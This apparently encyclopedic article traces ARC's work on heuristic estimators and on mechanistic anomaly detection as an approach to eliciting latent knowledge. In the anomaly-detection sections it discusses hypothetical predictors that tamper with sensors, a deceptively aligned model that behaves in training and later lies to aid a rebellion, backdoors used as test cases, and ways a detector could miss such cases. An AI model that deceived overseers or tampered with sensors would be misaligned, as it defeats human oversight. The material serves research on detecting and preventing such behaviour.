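The calculation for the pool table relies on the presumption of independence. If someone has estimates for P(A) and P(B) but knows nothing about how A and B are related, they estimate the chance of both as P(A) × P(B). More generally, they estimate the average of a product, E[XY], as E[X] × E[Y]. They keep these estimates until somebody notices a relationship. Christiano and colleagues did not claim to have invented this rule, which the mathematician Terence Tao had already stated in much the same form and which number theorists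 use constantly.

Twin primes are a standard example. These are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The chance that a number near N is prime is about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million, this is about 1/13.8, or 7.2%. If "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" are independent, the chance of both is 7.2% × 7.2%, or about 0.52%.

But they are related. A large prime n is odd, so n + 2 is odd too, and odd numbers are twice as likely to be prime as numbers in general. That doubles the estimate to 1.05%. For one n in three, 3 divides neither n nor n + 2, whereas independence would predict (2/3)², or four in nine, so the estimate falls by a quarter, to 0.79%. The same correction for 5 lowers it to 0.74%. Correcting for all the other primes brings it to 0.69%, about 1.32 times the original figure. Mathematicians expect no further correction to matter for large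 numbers, and this fits the data, but nobody has proved it.

Without these corrections the method can fail badly. It gives the same 0.52% chance that n and n + 1 are both prime, and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs. But one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The stated probability accounts for chance, but not for a relationship that everyone has overlooked.

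The paper's treatment of Fermat's last theorem includes small corrections and one that reverses the conclusion. The small ones adjust the estimate for a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴, where the presumption of independence gives a 2.8% chance that any solution exists in positive whole numbers. Ruling out solutions in which the larger of a and b is 6 lowers this to 2.3%. Multiplying a, b and c in any solution by the same whole number gives another solution, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Accounting for the uneven spacing of fourth powers raises it to 1.7%, and accounting for their remainders when divided by 5 raises it to 2.2%.

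For cubes, the same method gives a 100% chance of a solution. A search up to a million finds none, which should happen only about 5% of the time if the estimate is right. The explanation is that every large solution to a³ + b³ = c³ can be built from smaller ones, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Accounting for this fact changes the estimate from 100% to 0%.

### The heuristic estimator

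A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof, and reports that the statement is true, that it is false, or that the proof doesn't settle it. Once it accepts a valid proof, no further argument can change the result. Christiano and colleagues wanted a similar program for heuristic arguments, called a heuristic estimator. It takes a precisely defined quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a best guess, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). It returns an estimate even with no arguments, and each new argument can raise or lower that estimate. It takes a set of arguments because there can be good reasons to think X is large and also good reasons to think it is small, and the estimator must combine them.

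The estimator weighs the arguments it is given but doesn't look for them. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) later added that the estimator's output is only as sophisticated as those arguments.

This definition also covers random sampling, which "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" aims to exclude. The paper distinguishes inductive reasoning, which infers general behavior from examples, from deductive reasoning, which works forward from how something is defined. Suppose X is the sum of 2²⁵⁶ terms that seem equally likely to be positive or negative, and someone calculates 1,000 of them and finds that each equals 7. An inductive reasoner concludes that the other terms are probably also 7 and estimates the sum at 7 × 2²⁵⁶. A deductive estimator still expects the other terms to sum to zero, so it estimates 7,000.

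Christiano and his co-authors accepted that the inductive answer is far more likely to be right. If a circuit outputs 1 on 1,000 random inputs, they said, that is stronger evidence than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion. But they wanted to know why the pattern holds. Sampling works equally well on a circuit deliberately scrambled to hide how it works, so it can't depend on understanding the circuit. Banning randomness wouldn't rule out this kind of reasoning, because a fixed list of inputs that merely looks random gives the same result. "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" has no formal definition of "deductive" and relies on examples instead.

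"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" suggested testing a proposed estimator on informal arguments that experts already find convincing, such as the one for twin primes. Someone should be able to write a formal version of each argument that makes the estimator give the expected answer, and that answer should stay about the same even if an opponent adds misleading arguments. Someone could cheat by building the expected answers into the estimator, so ARC planned to keep a large private set of test cases.

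Christiano, Neyman and Xu sampled from the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking this figure too seriously because, without a formal standard for heuristic arguments, they could not measure how easily they could also have argued for something false.

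### From means to cumulants

Christiano and his co-authors began with boolean circuits rather than all of mathematics. A boolean circuit takes bits as inputs and combines them through simple gates, such as an AND gate, which outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1. The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. Sampling needs about 2²⁵⁶ runs to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹², while an argument based on the circuit's structure can sometimes distinguish them quickly.

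The simplest method treats the inputs to every gate as independent. In the paper's example, a circuit with three input bits outputs 1 when exactly one of two AND gates does. Each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8, so the method estimates that the circuit outputs 1 with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. The true probability is 2/8, or 25%. The estimate is too high because the two AND gates share an input, so their outputs tend to match.

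An appendix develops better methods for arithmetic circuits, which add and multiply ordinary numbers. The inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One example that shows how the methods differ is estimating the average of x × x × x, where x = z × z and z is one such input. The true average is 15.

Mean propagation goes through the circuit one step at a time and keeps only an estimated mean for each number. It adds means at a sum and multiplies them at a product. Since z has mean 0, it estimates a mean of 0 for x and for everything calculated from x. It ignores that both factors of x are the same number, which means x can't be negative.

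Covariance propagation also records how each pair of numbers varies together. The covariance of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], and a number's covariance with itself is its variance. The mean of a product is then the product of the means plus the covariance:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

This gives x the correct mean of 0 × 0 + 1 = 1. The next step requires the covariance between x × x and x, which involves three numbers at once. The method assumes that any such group follows a joint normal distribution, in which covariances determine everything else. One reason for this choice is that, of all the distributions with the given covariances, the normal adds the fewest assumptions. Under this assumption x has variance 2, x × x has mean 3, and the covariance between x × x and x is 4. The estimate for x × x × x is therefore 3 × 1 + 4 = 7, which is much closer to 15 but still less than half of it.

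Cumulant propagation adds what the normal assumption leaves out. A cumulant measures how several variables vary together beyond what smaller groups of them can account for. With one variable it is the mean, and with two it is the covariance. With three it is

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

Suppose X and Y are independent fair coin flips that score +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and Z is their product. Any two of the three are independent, so the covariance of each pair is 0, and covariance propagation would treat the three as unrelated. But XYZ is always 1, so their third cumulant is 1.

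In the circuit, the missing 8 is the third cumulant κ(x, x, x), which is always 0 in a normal distribution. If cumulant propagation tracks groups of up to four numbers, it can calculate this cumulant from the structure of the circuit, and the estimate becomes exactly 15. The method sets any cumulant it doesn't track to 0. Deeper circuits with more multiplications generally need larger groups.

Tracking every group soon takes a lot of computation, since a circuit with a million numbers has about half a trillion pairs. An argument π is a list of the pairs or larger groups that are worth tracking, and the estimator assumes that all the others are 0. Two arguments are easy to combine, because the estimator can track everything on either list. For large groups, a good list can reduce the computation from exponential to polynomial in the size of the circuit.

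Christiano and colleagues said that covariance propagation often gave much more reasonable estimates than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, and that higher cumulants improved them further. They didn't report the experiments or give any error figures, and they conceded that it is easy to build circuits on which covariance propagation does worse than nothing. ARC later returned to the method for wide random networks. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) still used all three methods as examples of estimates that come from a network's structure.

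### What an estimator should satisfy

The paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have. ARC's researchers knew of no estimator with all six, and did not think the six properties would be enough to make an estimator reasonable.

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so that Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y) whatever arguments the estimator has seen.
- The estimator respects proofs. Anyone with a proof that X is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
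- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

The properties about irrelevant arguments and independence are informal, because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or gives a reason to think two things are related.

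Even the simpler conditions rule out some natural estimators. An example is the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds on a quantity. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nothing more can be proved about them, this estimator gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products must equal 1, so the estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

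Cumulant propagation has every property on the list except respect for proofs. It can estimate that the average of a squared number is negative, even though proving that this is impossible takes one line. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z, and the argument doesn't mention X and Z. The method sets their covariance to 0 and calculates

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2.

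If X and Z are both closely related to Y, they are probably related to each other, so 0 is a poor guess for their covariance. Assuming as little as possible beyond the known covariances gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which changes the estimate to 0.42.

Replacing every negative estimate with 0 doesn't solve the problem, because it discards the information behind the estimate, returns the lowest possible value, and can break linearity. Filling in the missing covariances more sensibly works well and takes a manageable amount of extra time. But the same failure occurs with cumulants of larger groups of variables, and ARC didn't know how to fix it there without an exponential slowdown. ARC's main research priority on the problem was to find an estimator that keeps the useful information in cumulant propagation and never gives a negative estimate for a square.

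Neyman later tried a different estimator design for boolean circuits in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). His algorithm turns arguments into linear equations and inequalities relating the output probabilities of a circuit and of versions of it with some inputs fixed, and looks for estimates consistent with all of them. This makes linearity part of the design. That year, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues proposed the further condition that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

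### Cherry-picked arguments

A valid heuristic argument can make an estimate less accurate, whereas a valid proof never leads away from the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and an estimator with no information about them estimates their sum as 0. A proof that A = 1 then raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the correct argument has increased the error from 1 to 2.

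Fairly chosen arguments can mislead the estimator by bad luck, but someone can also mislead it on purpose. Given a long sum, for example, they can reveal only the positive terms, which makes the estimate too high even though every argument is true.

An opponent who reveals the negative terms doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a sum has 300 terms, 100 of them equal to 2 and 200 equal to −1, so the total is 0. One person argues that the sum is large and the other that it is small, and each reveals one term per turn. After 100 turns each, the first has added 200 and the second has subtracted 100, so the estimate is +100. It returns to 0 only when they have revealed every term. Christiano and colleagues gave an infinite version with shrinking terms, in which the true sum is finite but the estimate grows without limit. Knowing firm bounds on the answer doesn't help either. In another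 of their examples, the quantity must lie between −1 and 1, but well-chosen arguments can push the estimate back and forth between them forever.

To correct for cherry-picked arguments, an estimator would have to reason about who chose them and why, which the definition in "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" doesn't allow. The paper says the problem is probably limited to badly behaved quantities, but acknowledges that if cherry-picking could upset estimates of any quantity, no estimator could pass its test and the entire project would be in question. ARC still listed cherry-picking as an open subproblem in a later overview of its research, along with finding formal properties that an estimator can satisfy.

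### Whether there is always an argument to find

The project also assumes that patterns have explanations. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than they leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians found a heuristic reason, apparently only many decades later, and the underlying conjecture still has no proof. "Formalizing the presumption of independence" conjectures that patterns typically have such explanations, and that no true mathematical statement is a coincidence that looks impossible under every heuristic argument. ARC's researchers didn't expect anyone to be able to prove this for an interesting estimator. Their evidence was mostly their impression that mathematicians have explained a large majority of the patterns they have studied closely. ARC returned to the question in 2025 with a more precise conjecture about circuits.

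### Back to the vault

Only a short appendix of the paper discusses machine learning. When Erik Jenner introduced the paper to alignment researchers in *ARC paper* (Jenner 2022), he described it as not explicitly about AI alignment. The appendix suggests two uses for heuristic arguments. One is to estimate the chance of failures that are too rare to turn up in testing, or that occur only on inputs unlike those available for testing. The other is ELK. ARC's short post announcing the paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, explains the connection by quoting the appendix's version of the tampered camera example.

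An argument that explains a prediction by following the model's calculations might distinguish a real scene from a faked one, because the calculations differ even when the predicted videos don't. "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" cautioned that neither use was straightforward. Even a perfect estimator wouldn't find the argument for a particular network or decide which differences between two explanations matter, and the paper left both problems to later articles.

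## Mechanistic anomaly detection as the new approach to ELK, 2022–2023

ARC's 2021 report on ELK had suggested looking at why a model's answers are consistent, and during 2022 ARC moved almost entirely to that idea. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano published on 25 November 2022 after joint work with Xu, describes how explanations of a network's behavior might solve ELK. The method, mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), looks for outputs with unusual causes inside the model. Filan (2023), who interviewed Xu about the method, described the aim as detecting bad behavior without knowing exactly what it looks like.

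### The normal reason for a diamond on camera

In the vault example, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does stay there.
2. Find an explanation, π, of why the predictor so often predicts a safe-looking diamond in these situations.
3. Take a new plan for which the predictor also predicts a safe-looking diamond, and test whether π accounts for that prediction.
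4. Reject the plan if it doesn't.

The explanation has to account for why the predicted pictures contain millions of pixels arranged to look like a diamond, why several cameras show it from consistent angles, and why it looks the same from one moment to the next. ARC wanted an explanation in terms of the weights and the distribution of inputs, since these determine what the network does regardless of how it was trained. Saying that training fitted the predictor to a world with stable diamonds would not meet this requirement.

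For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation π might be that the cameras pick up light from atoms whose arrangement doesn't change. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture still doesn't change, but only because the robber built the fake to reflect light in the same way, so π doesn't apply. π doesn't apply to a perfect copy either. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, whereas in this swap a huge disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement behind. ARC thought it might be impossible to steal the diamond and have it look safe for the normal reason.

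Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while MAD looks for unusual processing. The two can give different results because a model can process a strange input normally or an ordinary input abnormally. Let f(x) be a number that measures the model's behavior on input x, such as whether it predicts a safe-looking diamond, and let E[f] be the average of f over the trusted data. For a new input x\*, the question in MAD is how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on the trusted data.

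MAD also avoids the problem of training a reporter to be a direct translator rather than a human simulator. A detector compares the predictor's calculations on a new case with those on trusted cases, so people don't need to recognize the tampering themselves. But a detector provides less information than an honest reporter would, since it can show that a case differs from the trusted ones without showing what happened.

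### Models with many reasons

A real model may have thousands of separate reasons for predicting a stable picture. Some of them may involve tampering even if nobody tampered with anything in the trusted data, because the predictor still gives tampering some small probability. ARC proposed choosing a threshold ε larger than the total probability of all the bad reasons. Suppose N separate mechanisms make the diamond look safe, with probabilities p₁, …, p_N. A set S of these mechanisms is "plausibly good" if

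(sum of p_k over S) ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).

The detector flags a new case if at least one plausibly good set doesn't explain it.

For example, suppose three mechanisms account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the safe-looking cases, and a set of mechanisms may leave out at most ε = 1% of those cases. A set without the 0.5% mechanism still covers 99.5%, so the detector flags anything that depends on that mechanism. A set without the 9.5% mechanism covers only 90.5%, which is too little, so cases that depend on that mechanism pass.

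This rule sometimes flags harmless cases. If a billion equally common mechanisms keep the diamond looking safe and ε is one in a billion, the detector can leave out any one of them, so it flags each one as it would flag tampering. Christiano considered this manageable, because people could make ε smaller or ask the AI system for plans whose reasons are closer to the usual mixture.

The rule fails if the sets can be arbitrary. Any new case has some feature that is rare in the trusted data, and someone could split the explanation into one part for inputs with that feature and another for inputs without it. The second part would explain nearly all of the trusted data but none of the new case, so the detector would flag every new case. Ordinary proofs allow splits like this. ARC hoped the structure of heuristic arguments would rule them out, so that choosing a set would be like picking terms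 from a sum.

### Good plans that work for new reasons

A more serious problem arises when people want the AI system to do something new. The diamond can look safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defense stops a robber, or because a robber tampers with the sensors. If the trusted data contains no robberies, a detector may flag both the clever defense and the tampering. In a comment on Christiano's post, Vaniver objected that in the typical important case, people want things done for unusual reasons.

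Christiano agreed that this was the more severe problem, and suggested solving it with a second sensor. If the diamond sits on a pressure plate, the fact that it is safe explains both the picture and the weight in normal cases. The detector would look for explanations that account for the trusted data and for each sensor's reading in the new case. It would flag the case if one of these explanations failed to account for the two sensors agreeing.

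If a clever defense protected the diamond, any explanation of the two readings has to include the fact that the diamond is safe, which also explains why they agree. If the readings were tampered with, an explanation can cover the faked picture and the faked weight separately and leave their agreement unexplained. ARC thought this was plausible for simple methods such as cumulant propagation but put the question aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

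Christiano thought a detector that rejected new mechanisms could be useful even without a solution. An AI system might still carry out plans that no human could understand, as long as the diamond appeared on camera for the normal reason. If the aim is only to catch a model misbehaving, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation for people to check.

### Catching a deceptive model

One such use is detecting deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects to benefit, then behaves badly once it judges that doing so is safe. In Christiano's example, a network trained to predict videos wants to maximize the number of paperclips. In training, it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive. After deployment, it decides to give false predictions that will help a robot rebellion.

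The same parts of the network may produce both behaviors, but the outputs vary with the model's beliefs about the world in training, where its decision to be accurate stays fixed, and with its strategy in the rebellion. A detector that flagged this change could let people shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case. ARC acknowledged that this might not be enough if a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if people couldn't judge the case correctly.

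This use is in some tension with the repair for clever defenses. A deceptive model pursues paperclips throughout, so at one level the reason for its behavior never changes. A detector lenient enough to accept a new defense might also accept the rebellion as a new way of pursuing the same goal.

### Tests on existing models

Christiano thought MAD was easier than ELK to study in practice, since existing models pose hard problems of anomaly detection but not hard cases of ELK. His cleanest test uses a backdoor, a hidden behavior that someone trains into a network and that particular inputs trigger. The detector has to recognize those inputs when they appear, which is much easier than examining a network to decide whether it has a backdoor. Christiano also suggested more natural cases. For example, a character in a language model's story might answer a question wrongly because the model doesn't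 know the answer, or because it expects the character not to know.

EleutherAI, a language model research group, later built detectors that use estimates of how a network's internal parts affect its output. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* (2024) reported very good results on many tasks, but none of these methods consistently beat simpler ones that look only at activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested detectors on deliberately modified language models and concluded that the approach might be useful in low-stakes applications but not yet in high-stakes ones. These experiments are weak evidence about ARC's proposal because they didn't use heuristic arguments, which nobody knew how to find for a language model.

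In late 2022, ARC was spending about a third of its research on defining heuristic arguments and another third on using them to detect anomalies, starting with backdoors in models that covariance propagation describes well. In October 2024, ARC still considered mechanistic anomaly detection its most promising way to tell mechanisms apart, though it later prioritized estimating networks' average outputs.

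### Gliders in the Game of Life

On 1 December 2022, Christiano gave an example of how an explanation could pick out an object that nobody had described in advance. In the example, scientists observe the Game of Life through two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal and fire when their cells are alive. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would fire exactly 100 steps later on 0.0001% of time steps, but this happens on 0.01%. The scientists guess that some object travels from A to B, and call it a glider. They don't know that a glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps.

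Christiano's example is a model trained to predict sensor readings in the Game of Life. He assumed that the model fills a grid with random cells, 10% of them alive, and simulates 1,000 steps. A heuristic argument that treats every cell as independent implies no relationship between the sensors. A better argument adds that a glider sometimes forms near sensor A and reaches sensor B if nothing gets in its way. Under this argument, both sensors fire about 0.004% of the time, which is less than half of the true rate but 40 times the rate for unrelated sensors. To test a new case, a program only has to check whether the glider's five cells appeared in the model's simulation and had a clear path.

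In this example, the test would give the wrong result for a glider gun, a pattern that produces a stream of gliders. People would call these gliders, but the argument includes the assumption that gliders form at random, so a detector would flag them. Christiano suggested using the two sensors to identify the glider as their common cause, as with the camera and the pressure plate, but he wasn't sure this would work.

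Christiano then applied the idea to a strawberry on a plate. The detector would not count a perfect atomic copy as a strawberry, because the copy's shape, color and taste don't go together for the usual reason, the shared history of strawberries. He first thought this was a flaw but came to think it was exactly right. If he asked an AI system to move him somewhere, he wouldn't want it to kill him and put a perfect copy at the destination. One reader replied that the copy would be acceptable.

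### The cost of finding an explanation

The scientists were given their explanation, but for a real network somebody would have to find one. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (16 December 2022) calls finding explanations the main technical risk in the plan. Christiano expected significant progress within six months on defining explanations and on checking whether they cover a new case, but he had no simple argument for why finding them should be feasible.

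Christiano first compared the task with interpretability research. If a single neuron represented the model's belief that a person is in front of the camera, finding that neuron would be the hard part of explaining why the model predicts pictures of faces, and the same neuron would distinguish a real person from a faked picture. He didn't expect a real model to have such a neuron, but he thought the point would hold for more complicated representations. ARC's plan therefore needs progress in interpretability, but not explanations that people can understand.

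Christiano then looked for a limit on how long the search for an explanation could take. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters. If some behavior, such as the words "happy" and "smile" tending to occur together, has an explanation with no more parameters than the model, then an exhaustive search for the explanation would take no longer than an exhaustive search for the model. Gradient descent is harder to analyze, but he thought it plausible that training could find the model and the explanation together.

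The Game of Life is a counterexample to the assumption about size. Its rules take perhaps 200 bits to describe, but the explanation of some pattern might involve a particular arrangement of 250 cells. Christiano replied that an arrangement can produce a noticeable pattern only if it often appears by chance, so a search that examines as many random cells as the model simulates should find it too. He knew of no clear counterexample to the broader claim that finding an explanation is no harder than finding and running the model, but he had no strong argument for it either. David Matolcsi published objections to this step and to MAD in spring 2025.

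Christiano also considered the objection that ARC had moved the whole difficulty of alignment into the search for explanations. His main answer was that a formal definition of "explanation" would turn a philosophical problem into a search with a clear measure of success. He thought this would be progress even if the search required too much computation.

### Prime numbers and their impostors

A detector also fails if two mechanisms differ but no fast program can tell which one produced a given output. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (27 December 2022) considers tests for prime numbers as a possible case. To test a number n, the Fermat test picks a random whole number a smaller than n, divides aⁿ by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail after one or two tries, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The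 smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because its prime factors are all different and subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 561 − 1 = 560.

Someone who knew only the Fermat test might use it as the definition of "prime". If they asked an AI system for a large prime with some extra property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers, they might receive a Carmichael number, which passes the test but is not prime. Similarly, a predictor might predict smiling people on camera both when people are happy and when someone has tampered with the camera, with nothing inside it that distinguishes the two cases. A search for plans could then settle on tampering, and even an honest system could not report it.

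Better tests for primes exist. The Rabin-Miller test uses the fact that if n is prime, a number's square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n only if the number itself leaves a remainder of 1 or n − 1. For n = 561 and a = 2, the test produces 67, whose square is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 can't be prime. But Christiano saw no obvious way for a program to turn the Fermat test into this one automatically, and people knew the Fermat test for many years before anyone found a fast test without its false positives.

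ARC had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient test could separate. Even so, Christiano gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The claim would have to hold for every possible circuit, and he thought the lack of a counterexample was weak evidence as long as nobody could define "distinct mechanisms" exactly. He gave the question priority anyway because a counterexample would cause problems well beyond MAD. It would make the penalties in the 2021 report useless, because gradient descent can't learn a reporter that no efficient program can implement, even with perfect labels, and interpretability would fail for the same reason.

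ARC had three fallback ideas in case the conjecture was false. The first was to protect the sensors so well that tampering would be harder than doing the task, but Christiano disliked relying on a balance of power against systems that would tamper if they could. The second was to make accidental tampering nearly impossible, then argue that any system that tampers deliberately must contain something that distinguishes tampering from honest work. The third was to define what it means for a model to know what is going on, and check that the models people use meet the definition.

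### Prizes for filling in a matrix, 2023

Work on the definition of an explanation soon ran into a narrower problem. Covariance propagation can imply an impossible negative variance, as it did for X − 2Y + Z in the 2022 paper. A table of covariances that never implies this is called positive semidefinite. On 3 May 2023, ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two questions:

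- Given m entries of an n × n table, including the whole diagonal, can a program decide in roughly n × m steps whether any way of filling in the rest makes the table positive semidefinite?
- Given a matrix A and a list of m entries of AAᵀ (A multiplied by its own transpose), can a program find, in roughly n × m steps, a positive semidefinite table that agrees with AAᵀ on those entries?

AAᵀ is the covariance matrix of the outputs of a layer with weights A when its inputs are independent and have variance 1. Calculating one entry takes about n steps, so calculating m entries takes about n × m. ARC asked whether a program could fill in the rest sensibly in about the same number of steps. Someone could also win by showing that the task is too hard, under any assumption about computational difficulty already in the literature.

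The offer was to last three months, but Christiano extended it to the end of September. By then he strongly suspected that the first question had no solution as ARC posed it, because ARC wanted extra digits of precision to take very little extra time. In a comment under ARC's announcement, he offered to reward a slower algorithm too, but said he wouldn't recommend starting work on the problem.

Nobody solved either question. ARC's *Matrix completion prize results*, published on 20 December 2023, announced three $500 awards for partial progress, to Elad Hazan, to Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos jointly, and to Shalev Ben-David. ARC concluded that the problems were hard and that it probably hadn't overlooked a simple solution.

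This result led ARC to ask less of its estimator. In early 2023 it had wanted the estimated variance of every combination of the tracked numbers to be at least 0. Neyman had meanwhile proved a related limit. If the classes of computational problems called P and PP are different, as most researchers believe, then no fast estimator with ARC's other desired properties can turn a proof that f(x) is never negative into estimates that are at least 0 for every x. At best, such an estimator can give an estimate of at least 0 for a particular x once it has a proof about that x.

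ARC expected to relax the requirement for covariances in the same way. An estimator could still set the covariance of X and Z to 0. It would have to revise its table of covariances once someone gave it a proof that the variance of X − 2Y + Z can't be negative, and might have to do so again for the next combination.

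## Measuring explanations and studying backdoors, 2023–2024

If an estimator can keep an inconsistent estimate until someone points out the inconsistency, people need to know when they can stop looking for more arguments. ARC's answer was to measure how much of a network's behavior an explanation still leaves to chance, a method it called surprise accounting. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which Jacob Hilton published in June 2024, describes the method.

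Hilton was responding to a study that ARC had supported. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others had trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to pick the largest number from a short list. They wrote several proofs that its accuracy was at least a certain percentage. The longest proof checked every possible input and gave the exact accuracy, while the shortest stated only that the accuracy was at least 0%. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure guaranteed a higher accuracy than others of the same length.

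But the shorter the proof, the weaker the best available guarantee. A proof has to allow for the worst way the parts of a network could interfere, even if they hardly interact, and these allowances add up. Hilton gave an example from image recognition. A neuron in an early layer detects curves, and a neuron in a later layer uses its output to detect them too. Proving that this circuit works would require ruling out that some other neuron cancels the first. Interpretability researchers normally assume there is no such neuron unless somebody finds one, and heuristic explanations rely on the same assumption.

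Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, drafted a heuristic explanation of the same small transformer, in which he approximated the interference instead of bounding it. His estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did, which was encouraging, though the draft covered only one tiny network.

### Counting surprise in bits

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. One coin landing heads is 1 bit, and ten heads in a row is 10 bits. ARC scored an explanation by adding two such quantities:

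total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation

The first term, the surprise of the explanation, is the number of unexplained coincidences in it. The second is how unlikely the behavior still looks to someone who accepts the explanation. These terms correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its guarantee, but unlike those, both are measured in bits, so it makes sense to add them.

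The Alignment Research Center's example is a circuit with eight input bits. The top half reduces the inputs to one output through a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections. The bottom half is another tree of the same shape on the same inputs, and a final gate combines the two. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

| What someone has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits left unexplained | Total |
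|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could equally well have been FALSE, so each adds 1 bit of surprise. Noticing that the final gate is an OR adds 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the surprise of each output falls to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.

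To see the pattern of NOT gates, someone has to compare each connection in the top half with the matching one in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one connection in each of the eight pairs has a NOT gate. In each of the seven later pairs, either both connections have one or neither does. These 15 coincidences count for 15 bits.

They also make the two halves tend to disagree. Matching signals in the first layer are always opposite, so their correlation is −1. If one of the next two matching gates is an AND and the other is an OR, their outputs are also opposite, but if both gates are the same kind, the correlation disappears. The estimate doesn't yet take the kinds of gate into account, so it treats the two cases as equally likely. The correlation then halves at each layer, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the chance of TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, which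 saves only slightly more than the 15 bits it used.

The last pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Noticing this for all seven pairs takes 7 bits and shows that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of them must be TRUE, so there is nothing left to explain. The example also suggests that an automatic search could get stuck at 107 bits if it kept only large improvements. Noticing the NOT gates improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the full explanation depends on it.

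### When to stop looking

Hilton knew that 23 bits was probably the minimum because he had built the circuit himself. He chose the top half at random, made a negated copy for the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR. Generating such circuits entirely at random would match all 23 features about once in 2²³ (8.4 million) tries, so producing this behavior takes about 23 bits of optimization.

The Alignment Research Center proposed comparing any explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. If an explanation has a total surprise of 107 bits, but only 23 bits of optimization went into producing the behavior, luck would have to account for the other 84. Unnoticed structure is far more likely. If the two numbers match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. A complete explanation should therefore have no more bits of total surprise than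 the bits of optimization that produced the behavior.

This standard also covers networks that memorize facts. A lookup table is a good enough explanation of such a network if no other explanation has a lower total. In the circuit example the best explanation amounts to a proof, but if the circuit instead computed a cryptographic hash function, Hilton would not expect any explanation to do better than treating its outputs as random.

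ARC hoped to use total surprise as a training objective. Researchers would start with a generic explanation containing adjustable numbers, such as a model of the network's activations, and use gradient descent to adjust them to minimize total surprise. They would probably have to do this while the network was training, to account for how optimization had shaped it, including any hidden backdoors. They could then use the fitted explanation to check the network's properties or detect anomalies.

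Counting bits is easier for the circuit than it would be for a real network, because each gate is a choice between two options and so naturally counts as 1 bit. The weights of a trained network are not choices of this kind, and Hilton gave no method for counting the bits of optimization in a training run. In October 2024, ARC still called surprise accounting an informal framework with many missing details.

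### An estimator that cannot predict its own errors

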